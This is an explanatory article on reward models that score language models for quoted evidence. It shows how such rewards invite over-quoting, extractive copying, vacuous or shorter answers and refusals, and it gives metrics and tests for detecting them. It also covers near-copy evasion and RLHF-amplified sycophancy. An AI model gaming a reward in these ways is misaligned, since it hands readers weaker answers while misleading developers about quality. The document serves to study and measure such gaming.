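# Over-quoting and copying in language models rewarded for quoted evidence

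## What a reward for quoted evidence is, and the two ways it can go wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by its probability given everything before it. These models can state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, which researchers call hallucination. A common remedy is to give the model source documents along with the question and train it to support its statements with them. During that training, a scoring procedure raises the model's score, or reward, when text from a source supports what the model wrote. This is a quote-support reward, whether the model quotes the source or only cites it.

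Rewarding quoted evidence can make answers easier to check, but it can go wrong in two ways. A model can over-quote, which means showing the reader much longer passages than its statement needs. It can also paste source text where the answer should be, which is called extractive copying. Neither lowers the support score by itself, because a source nearly always supports text copied directly from it.

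### Why developers reward evidence

In *GopherCite*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) compare two answers to the question of how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. DeepMind's language model Gopher replied with three years, 1932, 1936 and 1980, but Lake Placid did not host in 1936. GopherCite, a version of Gopher that DeepMind had trained to quote its sources, answered "two" and showed a Wikipedia snippet with the years 1932 and 1980. A reader can quickly check GopherCite's answer against the snippet, while checking Gopher's answer, or one that comes with only a web address, means finding the right place on a page.

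The people who rate answers during training face the same problem thousands of times. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI had addressed it shortly before in *WebGPT*. Their model browsed the web through text commands, including one that saved an extract from the current page. It stopped browsing when the extracts reached a maximum total length, if not earlier, and then wrote its answer from them. Labelers judged whether a reliable extract or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues argue that support is much easier to judge than truth, and that a clear procedure for judging it makes labelers agree more often. Even so, comparing two answers took about ten minutes, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

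The saving depends on the evidence being short. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model select short spans from the sources and then write each sentence from its spans. In question answering, the cited text behind a sentence averaged 48 and 65 tokens in two versions of the method, against 2,153 tokens for a baseline that cited whole documents. Across their tests, the shorter citations cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half. But *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that forcing citations down to single sentences made models' attributions worse. It leaves open how that loss compares with the gain for human checkers.

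### GopherCite step by step

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) documents every stage of GopherCite, a system whose components are now old. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives text from the results to Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher then writes a single string containing a claim, the title of a document, and a quote from that document, in that order. Percent signs and three kinds of brackets mark the three parts, so a program can parse the string and display the claim and quote in separate boxes. In an example about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim has four words ("A Great Dane dog") and the quote is a 22-word sentence that also names the four teenagers in the series.

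Since the model writes from left to right, the claim comes before its evidence. With $q$ for the question and $c$ for the documents, the probability of the whole string splits in two:

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{quote} \mid q, c) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{quote} \mid \text{claim}, q, c)$$

The model looks for a quote to fit a claim it has already written. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quote shows why the model made the claim.

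A model can also misquote. After a short round of supervised training (60 steps of imitating answers that raters had marked as good), Gopher produced verbatim quotes about 75% of the time. Constrained sampling is meant to prevent the remaining errors. A small program tracks whether the model is writing the claim or the quote. It allows any token in the claim, but in the quote it blocks every token that would not match the documents. The model can still continue the passage, end it or begin a new one, so the program keeps quotes verbatim but doesn't limit their length.

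Raters saw a question with two candidate responses and marked whether each was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". "Plausible" meant that the claim would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. For "supported", the instructions read: "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." Raters had to withhold this mark if they needed any extra information. The criterion doesn't reward brevity, so adding a sentence may earn the mark for a borderline quote and will rarely lose it for one that already suffices.

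Raters could consider brevity at a later step, when they chose the response they preferred after ticking the boxes. If only one response had both marks, it won. Otherwise raters could use secondary criteria, one of which favoured answers that "make you read less", for example by using shorter evidence. It is unknown how much weight raters gave this criterion compared with helpfulness or fluent English.

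The researchers used the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a rater would prefer, so that training can continue without a rater. Its training set held 33,242 pairs. People rated 27,425 of them, and the researchers built the other 5,817 by rule from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For instance, they paired "yes" with "no" over the same quote, or a real quote with one made of random sentences. These constructed pairs help the reward model judge whether a quote supports an answer, but none of the rules pairs a short, sufficient quote with a long one.

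The reward model's input matters as much as how people rated the responses. The model receives the question and the response, including the quote, but not the full document, because Menick and colleagues wanted its scores to be based on the same material a human user sees. Its score can therefore reflect the length of a quote, but not whether the page contained a shorter passage that would have sufficed or whether the next sentence on the page withdrew the claim.

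A reward model can be used in two ways. The easier is best-of-N, which samples N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts its probabilities toward the kind of answer that scored well. This doesn't require correct answers to imitate. Because training can push the language model toward one type of high-scoring text, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those it had at the start of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

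GopherCite's reinforcement learning also included a fixed penalty for malformed output, such as an empty claim, a quote that did not match its source, or a quote shorter than the minimum length of 5. The list of penalized errors includes no maximum length, so the one mechanical rule about length could only encourage longer quotes.

Human raters then judged the finished systems on 115 short factual questions that people had typed into Google and 121 requests for an explanation from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The figures are the percentages of responses that raters found both plausible and supported.

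| System | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The scores that DeepMind announced, 80% and 67%, are the best in their respective columns and come from different systems. The system that scored 80% used no reinforcement learning. Selecting the supervised model's answers with the reward model raised its score from 50.4% to 80.0%, so a bias in a reward can shape what users see even if nobody trains a model on that reward.

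An answer can score high for support and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's responses plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When a question asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, because if no web page states that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, the model has no quote to support a truthful answer.

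The GopherCite paper and its appendices don't report the lengths of claims or quotes before and after training, so they don't show whether training made the quotes longer. The only relevant figures are for training questions from ELI5, where the claim, quote and title together ran from 316 characters at the 5th percentile to 1,313 at the 95th.

### Replacing the rater with a support checker

Later developers automated the judgment. A support checker is a model that takes a sentence and some source text and estimates the probability that the text supports the sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, study the plainest reward one can build from it. Let an answer $y$ have $n$ sentences $y_1, \dots, y_n$, let $P$ be the passages the model received, and let $g(y_s, P)$ be the checker's probability for sentence $s$. The reward is the share of sentences that reach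 a threshold $\kappa$, which Pham and colleagues set at one half:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, g(y_s, P) \ge \kappa \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the sentence passes and 0 otherwise. An answer in which four of five sentences pass earns 0.8.

In GopherCite, the model being trained wrote a claim and picked a quote, and the reward model compared the two. The automatic version doesn't need a quote, because the checker compares each sentence of the answer with all the passages. When there is no quote to lengthen, the model can raise its score only by changing the answer itself.

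Current systems often combine a support score with other reward terms. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that searches and writes long reports, and gives citation quality a weight of 0.2 alongside terms for content, format and search. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a weight of 0.15 and scores each claim by the harmonic mean of how well the cited sources support it jointly and what fraction of them support it individually. If two sources together support a claim fully but only one does so alone, the claim scores 0.67 instead of 1. This discourages padding with irrelevant sources, but does not penalize a very long passage from a relevant source.

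*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) breaks answers to medical questions into claims and scores each one against the evidence. A claim gets +1 if the evidence entails it, −1.5 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither, with each score weighted by the checker's confidence. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) uses no checker and instead directly rewards word overlap with the relevant evidence and penalizes overlap with irrelevant text. It applies this reward to the model's reasoning before the answer, where shared wording matters less to a reader.

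Many of these systems learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that grades on a curve. The model writes several answers to the same question; *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trains a small model to find the paper a passage cites, uses eight attempts per passage, as do Pham and colleagues for their answers. Each answer's advantage, the weight with which training reinforces or discourages it, is its distance from the group's average reward $\mu$ in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

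$$A^{(i)} = \frac{R(y^{(i)}) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If four answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token of the first answer becomes more likely, including any the model copied, and every token of the last becomes less likely.

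Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers that developers collected beforehand. One answer in each pair counts as better, for instance because more of its sentences pass the checker, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. The model generates no new answers during training, but learning from the pairs still pushes it towards whatever the checker favours.

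### Over-quoting and extractive copying

An invented case shows the two failures apart. Suppose the question is why the town of Velden closed its footbridge, and the source reads:

> The Velden footbridge opened in 1931 and carried about 900 people a day. The council closed it in March 2019 after inspectors found rust in eleven of the twenty-four rods that hold up the deck. A ferry has run from the east bank since April, and the council expects repairs to take three years.

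| | Answer | Evidence quote |
|---|---|---|
| Answered well | Nearly half of the rods carrying the deck had rusted. | The second sentence (22 words) |
| Over-quoted | Nearly half of the rods carrying the deck had rusted. | All three sentences (54 words) |
| Copied | The council closed it in March 2019 after inspectors found rust in eleven of the twenty-four rods that hold up the deck. | The second sentence (22 words) |

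All three responses count as "supported" under GopherCite's definition, and an accurate support checker would pass them all. But a checker could wrongly reject the first answer if it fails to calculate that eleven out of twenty-four is nearly half. The copied sentence doesn't carry this risk, even though its "it" no longer refers to anything.

Over-quoting is a fault in the evidence, so it can occur even when the answer is excellent and in the model's own words. The reader still has to search 54 words for the 22 that matter. To detect it, a judge has to check whether the evidence is sufficient and then ask which parts of it the statement requires. Annotators in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) work in that order, with segments of recordings instead of text. They first decide whether the cited segments together establish a fact, and then tick only the segments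 strictly necessary to prove it. Surplus segments lower the score, which penalises what the paper calls "citation dumping".

Extractive copying is word-for-word copying from the sources in the answer itself, with or without quotation marks. An entire answer can be copied even when its evidence quotes are short. Copying is usually measured by copy share, the fraction of an answer's words that fall inside verbatim matches with the sources. Here, a match must be at least five words long. Copy share is 100% for the copied answer about the bridge and zero for the other two.

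Both failures appear in the GopherCite samples that Menick and colleagues print for randomly chosen questions. One user asked what the sun on Uruguay's flag represents. The model named the Inca sun god Inti and quoted nearly 120 words. The first 15 answer the question, and the rest cover the flag's colours and the number of its stripes in 1828 and 1830. Another user asked why Swiss watches are so sought after. The quote was short, but the model copied 13 consecutive words of its 21-word answer from it. Those words are about watches at every price and hardly explain the demand. Raters marked both responses plausible and supported. Two samples are weak evidence of how often this happened or whether training made it more frequent.

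The two failures also need different remedies. Software can trim an overlong evidence quote after the model has finished, without changing the answer. If the answer is the copied passage, trimming removes the answer, so the developer has to change what the model writes.

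## Measure how much of an answer is copied

A short program can measure verbatim copying by comparing the answer's words with those of the sources, without a support checker or a human rater. If responses have a separate field for an evidence quote, as GopherCite's did, the program should leave that field out, or every response will look copied.

### Copy share, step by step

Pham and colleagues use this procedure:

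1. Put the answer and the passages in lower case and split both into words.
2. Slide a window of five consecutive words along the answer, one word at a time.
3. Whenever the same five words occur in a row in a passage, mark all five in the answer.
4. Divide the number of marked words by the number of words in the answer. The result is the copy share.
5. Do the same for each sentence, ignoring list markers, headings and emphasis. A sentence with a copy share of at least one half is copied, and any other sentence is authored.

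For an answer $y$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and passages $P$:

$$c(y) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{k : \text{a five-word window of } y \text{ that contains } w_k \text{ occurs in } P\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

Take one sentence about the Velden footbridge as the source:

> The council closed it in March 2019 after inspectors found rust in eleven of the twenty-four rods that hold up the deck.

Suppose the model answers:

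> Officials shut the bridge **after inspectors found rust in eleven of** its rods.

The answer has 13 words, which make nine windows. Three of them, starting at "after", "inspectors" and "found", occur in the source. Together they cover the seven words in bold. The copy share is 7/13, or 0.54, and the sentence counts as copied.

Both cut-offs are conventions, and the sentence above is close to both. Turnitin, text-matching software that teachers use to check essays, has a longer minimum. According to Turnitin's *How exclusion filters refine the Similarity Report*, the filter for small matches hides matches shorter than eight words, and teachers can raise that limit but not lower it. With an eight-word minimum, the copy share of the sentence above would be zero. A five-word minimum catches more copying, but it also catches long names and fixed phrases that nobody could reword.

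Averaging the copy share over several minimum match lengths makes it depend less on a single cut-off. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, define L-uniqueness as the share of a text's words that are not part of any match of $L$ or more words with a large collection of web pages. If the passages replace the web pages and $L$ is 5, L-uniqueness is one minus the copy share. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a test of how original language models' writing is, averages L-uniqueness over every $L$ from 5 to 12. The sentence about the bridge has a copy share of 0.54 when $L$ is 5, 6 or 7 and zero from 8 upwards, so its average over the same range is 0.20.

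The one-half rule for sentences also needs care. Before training, 11.3% of the authored sentences that Pham and colleagues measured had a copy share between 40% and 50%, so a slightly lower threshold would have counted many of them as copied. An answer made of 20-word sentences, each with an eight-word match, has a copy share of 40%, but none of its sentences count as copied. Reporting both the copy share of the whole answer and the share of its sentences that are copied is safer.

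### Coverage and density

Copy share doesn't distinguish one long block of source text from several five-word pieces. Two older measures do so when used together. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised them to describe how much editors borrow from an article when they summarize it. Their program starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words, beginning there, that also occurs in the article. It records that run as a fragment and continues after it. If the word doesn't occur in the article at all, the program counts it as new and moves on by one. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of fragments, $|f|$ for the length of a fragment and $|S|$ for the length of the summary:

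$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of words that belong to any fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Three imaginary answers of 20 words show why a developer needs both:

| What the answer borrows | Coverage | Density | Copy share |
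|---|---|---|---|
| One fragment of 10 words | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Five fragments of 2 words | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Four fragments of 5 words | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The first two answers have the same coverage, although only the first copies a passage. Their densities differ: the first has a density of $10^2/20 = 5$ and the second $5 \times 2^2/20 = 1$. But the first and third answers have the same density, although only the third is entirely copied.

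A fragment can be a single word, so coverage is usually higher than copy share. The sentence about the bridge has a coverage of 0.69, because coverage also counts "the" and "rods". High coverage doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer, since, as Grusky and colleagues point out, a writer can rearrange an article's words to express ideas that the article doesn't contain. Density grows with length, so it is comparable only between answers of similar length. An answer copied in one piece has a density equal to its number of words, so a 70-word copy scores five times as high as a 14-word copy.

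We can't tell from these numbers whether copying is a fault. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply coverage and density to answers written from retrieved documents, and they train a model to copy more. They have fields such as medicine in mind, where rewording can introduce an error.

Coverage also helps a developer interpret a support score. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted examples of news headlines into four groups by coverage and trained one headline-writing model on each, without any technique for improving accuracy. The four models' average coverage ran from 50% to 87%. As coverage rose, annotators judged headlines faithful to their articles more often, from 72% of judgments to 89%. The curve through these four points shows how much faithfulness a model can gain by copying alone.

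A method then has to beat the curve, not just the original model. Loss Truncation, a technique for reducing errors, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% at that coverage, so the whole gain could have come from copying.

### Near-copies and paraphrases

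A string match ends at the first changed word. If the answer about the bridge had "discovered" in place of "found", its longest match would be four words and its copy share would fall from 0.54 to zero. This happens in one of the sample answers that Pham and colleagues print. A passage about the California lottery contains the sentence "Merchandise prizes over $5,000 are subject to 33 % Federal withholding." One model wrote "Merchandise prizes over $5,000 are specifically subject to a 33% federal withholding rate." The added words limit the longest match to five words, so the sentence counts as authored.

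Errors in the source have the same effect. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce books from its training data. For one passage, the probability of the exact text was zero, but the probability of a text within five edits of it was 0.863, because the stored copy of the book contained a typo that the model corrected. Web pages and scanned documents contain many such errors.

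A measure that allows gaps between matching words detects most of these cases. ROUGE-L precision takes the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and the source, even with other words between them, and divides its length by the length of the answer. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) uses this ratio to measure how much a chatbot's replies copy. When "discovered" replaces "found" in the sentence about the bridge, the ratio falls only from 0.69 to 0.62. The lottery sentence scores 0.77 because 10 of its 13 words appear in the same order in the source sentence.

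Pham and colleagues call an authored sentence a near-copy if its ROUGE-L similarity to the closest passage sentence is at least 0.8. This limit is strict, since the median authored sentence in their data had a ROUGE-L precision of 0.42, and even the lottery sentence scores just below the limit. If a model copies a sentence but replaces every fifth word, the sentence scores exactly 0.8 and has a copy share of zero. Reporting the share of near-copies next to the copy share would reveal a model that had learned to make such replacements. Reading a sample of sentences that score between 0.6 and 0.8 would show whether the limit is too high for the sources in use.

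Detecting looser paraphrases requires comparing meanings. Lu and colleagues represent each word as a vector, so that words with similar meanings lie close together, and count two snippets as a match if their words lie close enough to each other. They measured the share of words outside any match of at least 11 words in novels by human writers and in text from the language model OLMo. The two shares differed by 3.7 percentage points when only exact matches counted, and by 16.3 points when close paraphrases counted too. *CreativityPrism* leaves out this kind of matching because it takes a lot of computation and its results depend heavily on how similar two snippets must be to count as a match.

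A score for similar meaning is a poor measure of copying in answers based on sources. *CopyBench* (2024), which tests models on copyrighted fiction, distinguishes literal copying from non-literal copying, where the text resembles the original only at a more abstract level. Non-literal copying may be a fault in a story that is supposed to be original, but an answer that restates its source in different words is what a quote-support reward should produce. A score for similar meaning can't separate such an answer from a lazy paraphrase.

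### Marked quotations and silent copying

The copy test gives a sentence the same score with or without quotation marks, but the marks show readers whose words they are reading. Turnitin has a filter that excludes matches inside quotation marks or indented blocks, so a teacher can look only at unmarked matches. A developer can make the same distinction by calculating the copy share twice, first counting all copied words and then only those outside quotation marks, and dividing by the full length of the answer both times. The second figure is the share of silent copying, and the difference between the two is the share of marked quotation.

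Models sometimes put quotation marks around words that are not in the source, so the program should also check each quotation against the passages and report the share that do not match. It should not use another of Turnitin's filters, which excludes any sentence with a citation, because that would hide all the copying in a system that cites a source after every sentence.

### What to report beside copying

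A model can lower its copy share without writing better answers, and over-quoting doesn't affect copy share. The following measures detect both problems.

| Measure | Definition | Why copy share is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Words per answer | A model can avoid copying by writing less |
| Refusal rate | Share of answers in which every sentence declines to answer | A refusal copies nothing |
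| Vacuous share | Share of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts from the question alone | Empty sentences are in the model's own words |
| Supported authored sentences | Number per answer | Copy share doesn't show how much correct content the model wrote itself |
| Quote length | Mean words per evidence quote, and quotes per answer | Evidence quotes lie outside the answer |
| Share of source taken | Words reproduced from a source, divided by the source's length | A short quote can be most of a short source |

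The test for vacuous sentences reuses the support checker $g$ from the reward, with the question $q$ in place of the passages. Sentence $y_s$ is vacuous if

$$g(y_s, q) \ge \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is again one half. If someone asks why the town of Velden closed its footbridge, the sentence "Velden closed its footbridge" passes without any evidence. It is authored and supported, and tells the reader nothing.

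Counting the supported sentences a model writes itself shows when its error rate has fallen because it writes less. Suppose a model writes four sentences of its own per answer and one is unsupported, an error rate of 25%. If training teaches it to write a single safe sentence, its error rate falls to zero, but the reader gets one supported sentence instead of three.

A different checker from the one that supplied the reward should count these sentences, since the model may have learned the reward checker's mistakes. Pham and colleagues count supported sentences with a second checker and errors with a language model from a different family. When they tested that language model against human labels, the average of its accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the reward checker.

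The normal copy share varies with the type of question. Before any training, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B had a copy share of 39% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 13.5% on requests for explanations from ELI5. A trained model should therefore be compared with the same model before training, on the same questions. Pham and colleagues count a model as taking a shortcut if its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate rises by more than 3 percentage points, or if its answers shrink below 85% of their original length. Under this rule, 55 of the 60 results for the other training methods they tested involved a shortcut. A 10-point margin lowers that number to 29, so it is best to fix the margin before seeing any results.

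Unlike the other measures, the share of a source taken is divided by the length of the source. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, measures memorized text this way, dividing the longest shared sequence by the length of the original text rather than the model's output. The 22-word quote about the Velden footbridge is 41% of its 54-word source, but would be 0.4% of a 5,000-word article. The program should combine everything that an answer and its evidence quotes take from one source, counting overlapping passages once. The resulting share also matters for copyright.

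### Checking whether longer quotes explain better evidence

Measuring quote length is especially important when a developer reports that training improved a model's evidence, because evidence is often scored by recall, the fraction of the passages marked by human annotators that the model's quotes contain. Over-quoting raises recall, and a model that quotes the whole document has perfect recall.

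Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ruled this explanation out in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B contracts and asked it to judge, quoting evidence, whether each contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. They trained the model in two ways, neither of which used the passages that annotators had marked. One version learned from the correct verdicts alone. The other learned from generated answers that had reached the correct verdict and were chosen by how closely their quotes matched the contract. The researchers compared the model's quotes with the annotators' passages on 1,188 test questions. Precision in the table is the fraction of the model's quoted passages that annotators had also marked.

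| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.351 | 0.415 | 0.411 |
| Precision | 0.830 | 0.882 | 0.859 |
| Responses with only verbatim quotes | 59.7% | 72.9% | 70.1% |

The average quote was 223 to 233 characters long in all three versions, and responses with quotes averaged 1.11 to 1.19 of them. The better recall therefore didn't come from longer or more numerous quotes. Precision is further evidence of this, because padding would have lowered it.

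The cause of the improvement is less clear. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the version trained on verdicts improved by quoting evidence on more of the test questions, but in their own figures the share of questions on which it quoted anything fell from 96.5% before training to 93.4% after. They also trained each version only once, on one collection of contracts.

An average can hide a few very long quotes among many short ones. That is unlikely here, because the number of quoted passages that annotators had not marked fell from 173 to 134 in one trained version and to 162 in the other. A developer without human-marked passages can't make that check, and should report the 90th percentile of quote length along with the mean.

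## Work out what the reward pays for

A developer can check before training whether copying earns a higher quote-support reward. The check needs several answers per question from the untrained model, the support checker that will supply the reward, and the copy test. Pham and colleagues applied it to the plain reward, which is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker marks as supported.

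### A formula for the incentive to copy

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which the model copied $n_c$ and wrote the other $n_a$ itself. Let $s_c$ be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and $s_a$ the same share for the authored ones. The answer then has $n_c s_c + n_a s_a$ supported sentences. Dividing by $n$, and writing $\rho = n_c/n$ for the share of copied sentences, gives the reward:

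$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

This is linear in $\rho$, with slope $s_c - s_a$. If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than authored ones, the slope is positive, and the model can raise its reward by copying more, even if the sentences it writes itself become no more reliable.

To estimate the slope, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from four untrained models. On the factual questions of ASQA, the checker found 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences unsupported, but only 4.2% of its copied ones. So $s_a$ is 0.847, $s_c$ is 0.958 and the slope is 0.111. The expected reward is $0.847 + 0.4 \times 0.111$, or about 0.891, if the model copies 40% of its sentences, and about 0.936 if it copies 80%, even though its authored sentences are no better supported.

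The average combines two opposite cases. Take an answer of five sentences, and suppose the model replaces one of its own with a typical copied one. If its own sentence would have failed the check, the expected reward rises by 0.19. If it would have passed, the expected reward falls by almost 0.01, because copied sentences occasionally fail too. The incentive therefore comes entirely from sentences the model would get wrong, and it differs a lot between types of question. These are the figures for Qwen3.5-9B:

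| Questions | Authored, unsupported | Copied, unsupported | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 15.3% | 4.2% | 0.111 |
| RAGTruth (everyday search questions) | 7.7% | 3.4% | 0.043 |
| ClapNQ (questions with one passage each) | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.025 |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | 23.9% | 3.0% | 0.209 |

Copying raises the reward about eight times as much on ELI5 as on ClapNQ. Yet the untrained model copies least on ELI5, because passages from the web rarely contain a ready-made explanation. A low copy share before training therefore doesn't mean that a reward is safe.

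A small slope isn't reassuring either if the developer trains with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. In a group of two answers, rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 produce almost the same advantages as rewards of 1.0 and 0.5. With a smaller slope, copying determines which answer gets the higher reward in fewer groups, but in those groups the advantages are about as large as they would be with a steeper slope.

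### A more accurate checker would leave most of the gap

The gap could be a fault of the checker. Pham and colleagues cite earlier findings that such checkers tend to accept a sentence that shares many words with the source, whether or not the source supports it. To see how much this mattered, they scored the same samples with two checkers not used in the reward. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and AlignScore did so in 15. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 rejected 17.4% of authored sentences and 6.1% of copied ones, while AlignScore rejected 12.2% and 6.3%. Ladhak and colleagues had also found, in headline writing, that every automatic measure of faithfulness they examined tended to give higher scores to models that borrowed more words from the source.

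Those checkers could all share the same bias, so the human labels are better evidence. RAGTruth contains language model answers in which people marked every passage that the sources don't support. Across 131,087 sentences, the annotators found errors in 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the lowest copy share to 0.6% in the tenth with the highest.

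Copied sentences are more faithful to their sources, so even a perfect checker would reward copying. On the RAGTruth answers, replacing the checker with human judgment would give a slope of about 0.10. For rewards on the reasons a model cites, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends running the automatic verifier on constructed cases with known correct scores before training, and measuring how far its scores differ from them. In the paper's experiments, training a 4-billion-parameter model against an overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every run. This test finds sentences that the verifier wrongly accepts, but it would miss most of the incentive to copy, because accepting a copied sentence is usually correct.

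The human labels don't show that copying would have fixed the sentences that failed. Models may copy simple facts and use their own words for harder sentences that combine several passages. But the reward doesn't require a copied sentence to make the same point as the one it replaces, so a model can pass the check with a less useful answer by replacing a difficult comparison of two passages with a sentence copied from one of them.

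The incentive also extends to text the copy test misses. Pham and colleagues sorted the non-vacuous authored sentences of two models into thirds by similarity to the closest sentence in the passages.

| Authored sentences | Mean ROUGE-L similarity | Supported, reward's checker | Supported, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar third | 0.27 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Middle third | 0.40 | 86.2% | 82.9% |
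| Most similar third | 0.57 | 91.4% | 89.2% |

So a model can raise its reward by staying closer to the source's wording without matching five words in a row. No one has published human labels for these thirds, so it's unclear how much of this difference is real and how much comes from a bias towards shared words.

Long and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion from similar data. They compared six models' answers to the 839 questions in RAGTruth's question-answering section and found that the models that copied more had fewer unsupported passages, so they trained models to copy. With 365 training examples, they raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FaithEval to 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. FaithEval gives a model credit for following the supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training, so copying suits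 the task well. Both groups agree that copied text is more faithful, but they disagree about whether a developer should want it, which depends on what readers need from the answer.

### Test for the incentive in the model's own samples

The slope compares sentences, but GRPO and best-of-N compare whole answers to the same question. A second test therefore checks whether answers with more copied text get higher rewards than other answers to the same question.

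Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result that justifies this test. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any measurable behaviour. Let $g$ be the amount of the behaviour in an answer, here its copy share. Let $\pi_0$ be the untrained model and $\beta$ the strength of the optimization. For the ideal result of training, $\pi_\beta$, which trades reward against distance from the untrained model,

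$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta R}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

The left side is the change in average copy share. The denominator on the right is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Copying increases if answers with a high copy share tend to have a high value of $e^{\beta R}$. When optimization is weak, a developer can use $R$ in place of $e^{\beta R}$. The right side depends only on the untrained model, so a developer can estimate it without any training.

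Here is an invented case in which a model has only four possible answers to a question, all equally likely:

| Answer | Reward | Copy share | Weight when $\beta = 10$, relative to the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.135 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.018 |

The average copy share is 0.40 before training. The covariance between reward and copy share is small but positive, at 0.015. After ideal training with $\beta = 10$, each answer's probability is proportional to its weight, and the average copy share is 0.54. With much stronger optimization, the model would give only the first answer and the copy share would be 0.6.

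Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theorem implies.

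In the samples from Pham and colleagues, the more an answer copied, the higher its reward was compared with other answers to the same question. This held for every model and dataset. Picking the highest-reward answer out of eight also raised the copy share in every case. A developer who uses a support checker only to choose among finished answers, not for training, should therefore expect more copying too.

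The whole check takes four steps:

1. Sample at least eight answers per question from the untrained model, with the prompt that training will use.
2. Calculate $s_c$, $s_a$ and the slope separately for each type of question.
3. Within each question, calculate the covariance of the reward with copy share, then average over questions. Comparing answers across questions could mislead, because a question with an easy passage may produce both more copying and higher rewards.
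4. Compare the copy share of the highest-scoring answer in each group with the group's average.

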